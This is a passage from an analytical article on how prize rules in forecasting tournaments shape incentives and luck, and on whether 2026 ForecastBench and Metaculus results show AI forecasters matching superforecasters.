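The best entrants make nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score, and together they have about the same chance of winning as one of them would alone. The entrants who are off by about 10 points differ much more from one another. A few of them happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions, and the luckiest of these outscores all of the best entrants.

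A simpler case shows how the numbers of questions and entrants affect the result. Suppose every event is a coin toss. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time. Each rival says 40% or 60% at random, which makes their Brier score 0.01 worse on average. Over 100 questions, any one rival has about a 14% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. The table shows the perfect forecaster's chance of finishing first if they win ties.

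| Questions | 1 rival | 10 rivals | 100 rivals | 300 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 23% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 400 | 98% | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 81% |

Adding questions raises the perfect forecaster's chance of winning much more than limiting the number of rivals does. Increasing the rivals from 10 to 300 cuts that chance from 23% to almost zero with 100 questions, but only from 99% to 81% with 1,000.

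The model exaggerates the problem, as Aldous acknowledges. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes, so 300 entrants don't get 300 independent chances to be lucky. Language models that share training data and news sources probably make similar errors too. The paradox also weakened when he made even the best entrants less accurate. When the smallest error was 5 points or more instead of 0, the chance of winning soon began to fall with rank, although winners were still spread widely.

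### A lottery for each event

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest whose winner follows automatically from the forecasts and outcomes can always give entrants a strict reason to be honest. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while an entrant can choose from infinitely many forecasts, so some dishonest forecasts must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is to add chance deliberately. After each event, a lottery awards one point, and forecaster i wins it with probability

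1/n + (1/n) × (S_i − the average score of the other n − 1 forecasters),

where S_i is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score. The formula borrows its comparison with the other entrants from a payment rule by Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. The forecaster with the most points at the end takes the prize.

In the example of the ten forecasters, each has a 10% chance of the point if all say 60%. If one says 100% instead, their chance is 11.6% if the event happens and 3.6% if it doesn't. With a 60% chance of the event, that averages 8.4%, so exaggerating now lowers their chance of the point.

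Honest reporting is the best strategy under this rule because a forecaster's report affects only their own score, S_i. The other forecasters' scores change the chance of winning the point, but not which report makes it largest. If news about one event tells a forecaster nothing about the others, a higher chance of winning any point also raises the chance of winning the tournament. If events are related, the organisers can draw a single event at random and give the whole prize to the winner of its lottery. Honest reporting is still the best strategy in that version, but even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning.

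The lottery's drawback is that it obscures most of the difference in skill. Suppose ten forecasters answer 300 questions about events that each have a 70% chance of happening. The best forecaster always says 70%, and the other nine are 14 points too high or too low at random, so their Brier scores are 0.02 worse on average. If everyone reports honestly, ranking by total score picks the best forecaster about 97% of the time. With a lottery for each event, the best forecaster has a 10.2% chance of winning each point, compared with 9.98% for each of the others, and wins the tournament about 12% of the time.

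Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, found a way to reduce this cost. Witkowski and colleagues had guaranteed a good choice if the number of events grew in proportion to n² log n. Frongillo and colleagues showed that n log n is enough for the event lottery, and that it can't do better than that. They then replaced it with a single draw at the end, in which

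P(forecaster i wins) = e^(ηT_i) / (the sum of e^(ηT_j) over all forecasters),

where T_i is the forecaster's total score and η controls how strongly the draw favours high totals. If η is small, one event barely changes the sum at the bottom, so a forecaster's chance rises almost in proportion to their score, and honesty is nearly optimal. They prove that no sensible forecaster will then report a probability more than 4η from their belief. The number of events now needs to grow only with log n.

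The next table shows how many events it takes for the best of the same forecasters to win 95% of the time. It assumes η = 0.0125, which keeps every report within 5 points of the forecaster's belief.

| Prize rule | 10 entrants | 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone is honest | 270 | 450 |
| Single weighted draw | 21,000 | 30,000 |
| Lottery for each event | 240,000 | 4.6 million |

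The single draw is a great improvement when there are many contestants, but it still needs far more events than any tournament offers. A tournament with 300 questions would do almost as well to pick its winner at random. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) know of no significant competition that has used either method, and they attribute this to the randomness. A contestant could have the best score and still lose the prize in a draw.

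### Scoring against the best forecasters

Srinivasan and colleagues try to remove luck from the scoring. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a very poor score for an excellent forecast. Their method, WOMAC, uses no random draw and scores each forecast by its distance from an estimate of the true probability. That estimate is the average forecast of the entrants who did best on the other questions, excluding the forecaster being scored.

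Researchers tested WOMAC scores on 50 questions from a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters, and on 58 questions from a US government programme with 304 forecasters. They repeatedly scored everyone on 5 to 40 questions, then checked whether WOMAC or Brier scores better predicted the forecasters' Brier scores on 10 other questions. WOMAC scores were clearly better predictors on both datasets. The average forecast of about the top 5% of forecasters came closest to the outcomes, though the exact share made little difference.

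That supports WOMAC as a way to identify skill, but the evidence that it encourages honest forecasts is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that scoring against the true probabilities would make honesty a stable strategy under certain assumptions, but WOMAC only estimates those probabilities, and old data can't show how entrants would respond to the new rule. WOMAC could also penalise a forecaster who is right when the other leaders are wrong. A developer who enters many similar bots might pull the average towards its own forecasts, so an organiser would have to limit entries before using WOMAC for prizes.

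### Prize rules in use

Kaggle's yearly contest on the US college basketball championship pays by rank. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams, and in 2017 the top five places won prizes. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit. Witkowski and colleagues quote him as saying, "I searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". He still needed good basketball probabilities, but he then adjusted them to improve his chance of a prize.

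The contest strongly rewarded variance. Frongillo and colleagues count 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events, but 2,278 is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams, and a knockout tournament plays only 67 of them. That puts the contest in the worst part of the table of coin tosses, with few questions and several hundred rivals. Entrants could also submit two sets of forecasts. For an even game, they could give one team 100% in the first set and the other team 100% in the second, so one set was certain to score perfectly on that game.

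Metaculus divides prize money among forecasters in proportion to the square of their total peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. This rule applies to its competitions unless a competition's own page says otherwise. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with a $1,000 prize pool, in which the only three positive totals, 1,200, 600 and 300 points, earn $762, $190 and $48.

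Squaring the total is a compromise between two other rules. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that paying in proportion to the total spread the money too thinly. The earlier rule used an exponential and had sometimes given one person more than 90% of the pool. Metaculus recalculated the prizes of past tournaments under each option and found that the square would have given the best forecaster 21% of the money on average and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the earlier rule.

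The spring 2026 bot tournament had a $50,000 pool. The table shows what some of the top ten bots would have received under each of three rules if those ten had shared the whole pool. The real prizes were smaller because bots below tenth place also earned a share.

| Place | Total peer score | Winner takes all | Square of the total | Proportional to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,442 | $50,000 | $7,450 | $6,160 |
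| 2 | 5,293 | $0 | $7,050 | $5,990 |
| 5 | 4,162 | $0 | $4,360 | $4,710 |
| 10 | 3,750 | $0 | $3,540 | $4,240 |

According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, none of the top ten bots scored well enough to stand out clearly from the others. The winner led by 149 points, while chance typically moves such a total by more than 500. A single $50,000 prize would therefore have rewarded a lead that was mostly luck, whereas prizes proportional to the square of each bot's score pay the first two nearly the same.

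Squaring the total score still rewards variance a little, because the average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance. For a bot that expects 4,000 points with a standard deviation of 690, the variance adds only 3%. If this bot believes an event has a 70% chance while the field says 60%, it would maximise its expected prize by forecasting about 70.2%, which is a negligible exaggeration. Metaculus's description of the rule as "essentially proper" for many independent questions is fair for such a bot.

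Short tournaments give bots more incentive to misreport their forecasts. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests, each with about 60 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. If MiniBench uses the default rule, an equally skilled bot would expect to score about 800 points, and its best report on the same event would be about 71%. In a contest with a single question where all the bots agree on 70%, every bot that reported honestly would score zero, and a bot that reported 71% would win the whole pool if the event happened.

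The rule is also weaker for poor bots, because a bot that expects a negative total can't lose money by gambling. A bad result pays the same as an average one. Metaculus pays no prize below $50, which removes some of this incentive. In the spring tournament, a bot would have needed at least 450 points, or about 1.5 per question, to win a prize.

A prize formula can't remove the whole incentive, because developers can advertise first place whatever it pays. Status can also work like a prize. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of superforecaster, so forecasters just below the cutoff had a reason to gamble and those just above it had a reason to hedge. Shared ranks weaken this incentive, because a lucky lead of 149 points then doesn't earn sole first place.

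## Checking a published ranking: AI forecasters and superforecasters in 2026

Superforecasters also set the human standard on ForecastBench. On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs the leaderboard, reported that AI systems had likely reached parity with them. FRI was responding to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from earlier that month. On 24 July Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. In August Dominus, a pseudonymous forum writer, published a reanalysis with the full method and a link to the code.

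Seven questions help to judge a claim like FRI's:

1. Which board does the claim cite, and what does that board leave out?
2. How many results support the score, and did early places last?
3. Did both sides answer the same questions at the same time?
4. Is the gap larger than chance would produce?
5. How many entries did the board test?
6. What would a trivial strategy score?
7. Does the scale stay the same over time?

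### The board behind the claim

FRI's post contained three main findings, each based on a different score.

| Finding | Score | Questions counted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters | Tournament board, overall | Market and dataset |
| Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters | Tournament board, market | Market only |
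| 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters | Preliminary board | Dataset only |

The 17 submissions beat the superforecasters only on questions generated from regularly updated data. FRI notes that AI systems may have an advantage on these questions because it helps to look up figures and calculate how often similar events have happened before. The tournament board covers both data and market questions and lets entrants use tools, extra information and combinations of models. It hides anonymous teams by default, and one of those teams also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

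FRI values market questions because they often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some don't, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can largely answer those from sports statistics and climate records. A high score on market questions is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment about politics or war than it may seem.

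### How much data each side had

Early rankings on the preliminary board had already proved unreliable once, when three of the four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters in March fell below them by April. Cassi's lead on market questions, which first appeared on 29 June, lasted longer. Cassi still led by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index in Dominus's August figures.

The name of the leading entry, Cassi-2026-05-10, includes the date of a forecasting round. The entry took the lead exactly 50 days after that date, which is how long new systems wait before joining the tournament board. It therefore probably overtook the superforecasters on the day it became eligible.

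If the entry's first round was 10 May, its oldest forecasts were 67 days old when FRI published the post. The entry's score could then include only questions that resolved within about two months, while the superforecasters' score included questions that had taken up to two years. The superforecasters' data was also limited, because only 57 of the 90 market questions they answered in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026.

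### Different questions, two years apart

In 2024, AI models and expert forecasters answered the same questions, and the experts beat the best model (p < 0.001), as Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report in *ForecastBench*. FRI has not published a human round since, and every newer system has answered different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes FRI's confirmation that "there is no overlap" between the two sets of questions. Hatch, who writes for Good Judgment, asks for a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules.

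ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment is a reasonable substitute for shared questions, but it can't show how well superforecasters would do on this year's events.

The conditions in 2024 may also have made the superforecasters less accurate. Good Judgment says they worked largely alone, with many questions, little time and few chances to update. It says about eight people answered each question, while even its simplest paid projects use at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. It also cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. ForecastBench therefore compares AI systems with the median of a few busy individuals, and a system that matches that median could still be less accurate than a team of superforecasters.

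### Whether the gap is larger than chance

FRI used bootstrapping to compare each system's overall score with the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least this much about 41% of the time by chance. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

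All four are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters at the 5% level, but some are closer than others. For someone with no other information, a p-value of 0.41 means about a 59% chance that the superforecasters are truly better, and a p-value of 0.14 means about an 86% chance.

The market scores leave room for a much larger difference between Cassi and the superforecasters than the one measured. Dominus gives Cassi an adjusted Brier score of −0.0220 and the superforecasters −0.0173, where 0 equals the market's accuracy and lower is better. The confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each score, so Cassi's lead of 0.0047 has a standard error of about 0.012. The 95% interval for the difference runs from Cassi being 0.020 worse to 0.029 better.

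For comparison, FRI reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.02 on the overall score, which FRI described as less than one major model generation. The data on market questions are consistent, or very nearly so, with a gap of that size in either direction.

A small sample makes it easier to call a system indistinguishable from the best humans. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on another AI system, made that claim about ForecastBench in November 2025, eight months before FRI announced it "for the first time". To demonstrate parity, a developer has to show that the whole interval for the gap lies within a margin too small to matter.

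### Correcting for 527 entries

The more systems a board tests, the more likely it is that one will beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that one respondent to an FRI survey warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If a system is truly 0.01 worse than a fixed human score and its own score has a standard error of 0.009, it has about a 13% chance of appearing better. With ten such systems and independent errors, the chance that at least one appears better is about 75%. Real systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the true figure would be lower.

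Dominus tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions beat the market, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times. Without correction for multiple tests, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market and two, Cassi's and the superforecasters' median, were significantly better. If the 90 entries that were not significantly worse, including those two, had all been exactly as good as the market, chance alone would have made about two of them look significantly better.

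Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of 5% × k/527. Every result up to the last one at or below its threshold counts as a discovery, and on average no more than 5% of the discoveries should be false. Holm's correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false discovery.

After correction, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, compared with 437 before. The number rose because so many entries were clearly worse that the corrected threshold reached about 0.042, while the uncorrected test used 0.025. No entry did significantly better than the market after correction. Cassi had the smallest p-value in that test, 0.004, but its threshold was 0.000095. The superforecasters had a p-value of 0.017 and a threshold of 0.00019.

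That last result depends on correcting each direction separately. If Dominus had pooled all the tests, the hundreds of losers would have raised the threshold to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have passed. But pooling would give little assurance about those two, because the error rate would stay far below 5% even if both were false winners among more than 400 true losers, so separate correction is right for a claim about winning.

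Dominus also argues that readers can accept the two p-values without correction, because other people had named both entries before the analysis began. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because FRI named Cassi for being in the lead, and most of the results behind that lead were probably still in the August data. A cleaner test would count only questions that resolved after 16 July.

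Some of the 442 entries that Dominus describes as scoring worse than the price they were shown may have matched or beaten it. An adjusted score of 0 corresponds to the due-date price, which was newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate by about 0.0076.

Cassi's lead over the older price would be about 0.030, or 3.3 standard errors if the standard error stayed the same. The p-value would be about 0.0005, which would still fail for a single entry but would pass if six entries did that well. Dominus's data aren't enough to tell whether anyone beat the price they were shown.

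### What copying the market price would score

An entrant can do fairly well on market questions without forecasting anything. Submitting the due-date price gives an adjusted score of 0. With the constant that ForecastBench adds before converting to the Brier Index, 0.0769 in August, that becomes

(1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3.

The price in the prompt is worse by 0.0076, so submitting it gives

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.9.

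Dominus calls this the copier line. Of the 273 entries on the published board, 204 scored at or below it.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| FRI's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Submitting the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
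| Cassi | 76.6 |

FRI runs its test models on the same questions with and without the price, so the second and third rows are a fair comparison. Having the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. But on average, the models' adjustments to the price made their forecasts worse than the price alone.

Some models do almost exactly that. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. GPT-4.5 was then the best language model on market questions, although several newer ones had been released.

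Good Judgment complains that FRI's July post didn't mention copying of market prices. Dominus found that some anonymous entries among the top 30 stayed very close to the market. For the closest, 67% of forecasts were within half a point of a market price. That doesn't prove copying, because many market questions have near-certain prices, and an independent forecaster would often land near those too.

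Copying the market price can't explain Cassi's rank, because Cassi scored well above both copier lines. Using the price wouldn't be cheating anyway, since the superforecasters also saw it. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

A harder test is whether a forecast adds information to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a group that builds forecasting systems, first predicts each outcome from the price alone. It then adds the model's forecast and measures how much the average log of the probability given to the actual outcome improves. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds and about 371,000 forecasts, language models improved it by about 0.001, which means they raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. For 23 superforecasters in July 2024, the gain was about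 0.09, or 9%.

The models in that study were mostly FRI's own test models with simple prompts, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series, and newer ones did no better than older ones. The study doesn't settle the question for Cassi. Outside submissions with research tools did somewhat better, but Vaticinus calls that result fragile. The human figure also comes from a single round.

Subtracting the market's score from everyone's score can't replace this test. If all the forecasters answered the same questions, the subtraction shifts every score by the same amount, so the order stays the same and the best copier can still come first. Ranking forecasters by independent insight requires a separate measure of it. The measure Vaticinus uses is too noisy to rank individual systems, but it can compare large groups.

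Good Judgment's other evidence about copying is a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did as well as the market, and its explanations cited market prices. But the Federal Reserve normally meets eight times a year, so the test covered only about 14 decisions. Good Judgment also says its forecasters gave the September 2025 cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was only 0.0064 worse than theirs.

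### A scale that moved

The superforecasters' Brier Index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts did not change. It fell because the constant in the index rose by about 37% as harder questions resolved. The table shows three sets of forecasts on both scales.

| Forecaster | Adjusted score | Index with April's constant (0.0561) | Index with August's constant (0.0769) |
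|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Best AI system in April | +0.0025 | 75.8 | 71.8 |

The superforecasters' April index is (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) × 100, and August's replaces 0.0561 with 0.0769. Everyone's index falls, and the gaps shrink because a square root rises more slowly as the number under it grows. The superforecasters' lead over April's best AI system falls from 4.5 points to 3.8.

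Good Judgment wrote in April that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's constant, the gap for the same forecasts is 33%. Both figures are calculated correctly, so a percentage comparison on this scale should include its date.

The drift also makes the AI systems' improvement look smaller. In the published figures, the best AI score rises only 0.8 points, from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August, while the superforecasters seem to get much worse. On August's scale, the best AI score rises 4.8 points and the superforecasters' score doesn't change. The drift did not put Cassi ahead, because it doesn't affect the order on any one day.

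Changing the scale can also change the forecast date of parity. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the Brier Index in March 2026, they extended a straight line through past progress. With the same data, the line reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027 on the old Brier scale and in May 2027 on the new index. The board's history file switched scales on 4 March without renaming its columns, so a chart drawn across that date shows a huge jump caused by the change of scale.

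Dominus suggests that FRI publish the copier line and quote the adjusted score, which stays fixed once a question resolves. This would take FRI very little work, since its software already calculates the numbers needed.

### FRI's caveats and the evidence since July

FRI had stated several of these limits itself. In the caveats section of its post, it warns that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and that results may shift as questions resolve. It adds that many systems' intervals share much of their range with the superforecasters', so the evidence fits a draw better than an AI lead. Dominus criticizes how people repeat the number, not FRI's own claim.

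Others often cite the result without those caveats. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the board's scores, says ForecastBench "directly compares" AI forecasts with human baselines. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and linked to FRI's July post. The same sentence cites the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI agents compete together and AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, called such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

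FRI does not appear to have published a direct reply to Good Judgment. It had promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. That round would fix the problem of old forecasts, but it may not settle who is better. The superforecasters' lead over the market varied by about 0.065 from question to question. If their gap to an AI system varies as much, detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 80% power would take about 330 resolved market questions that both had forecast. Even if all 90 market questions from the 2024 round resolved, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.019.

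Better evidence came on 1 December from Metaculus, whose summer tournament had ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to one of about 6 for the bots. That range rules out a gap as large as those in the first two quarters of 2025, when the professionals led by 17.7 and 20 points, so this test does show that the best bots have nearly caught up.

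The result applies to a team of strong bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, and when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places. Hatch also stresses that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. Still, the summer result meets most of Hatch's conditions and supports FRI's conclusion better than ForecastBench's own comparison does.

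### The same checks on a claim for the humans

Good Judgment compared its own forecasters with the prediction market Polymarket in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published on 4 November. Its forecasters had a better Brier score on 16 US Senate races, 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. Both forecast the same races as of the same day, so the comparison avoids ForecastBench's main weakness.

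The sample is small enough that one race can greatly change the gap in scores. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat, who won, a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had lost, the gap would have shrunk from 0.015 to 0.004. The scores also assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was undecided, although Good Judgment calculated that a Democratic loss there would widen its lead.

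The 16 races were also not independent tests. Superforecasters gave Democrats higher chances than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. Those races account for about four-fifths of the gap. If one national swing towards the Democrats decided them, they are closer to one correct call than to four.
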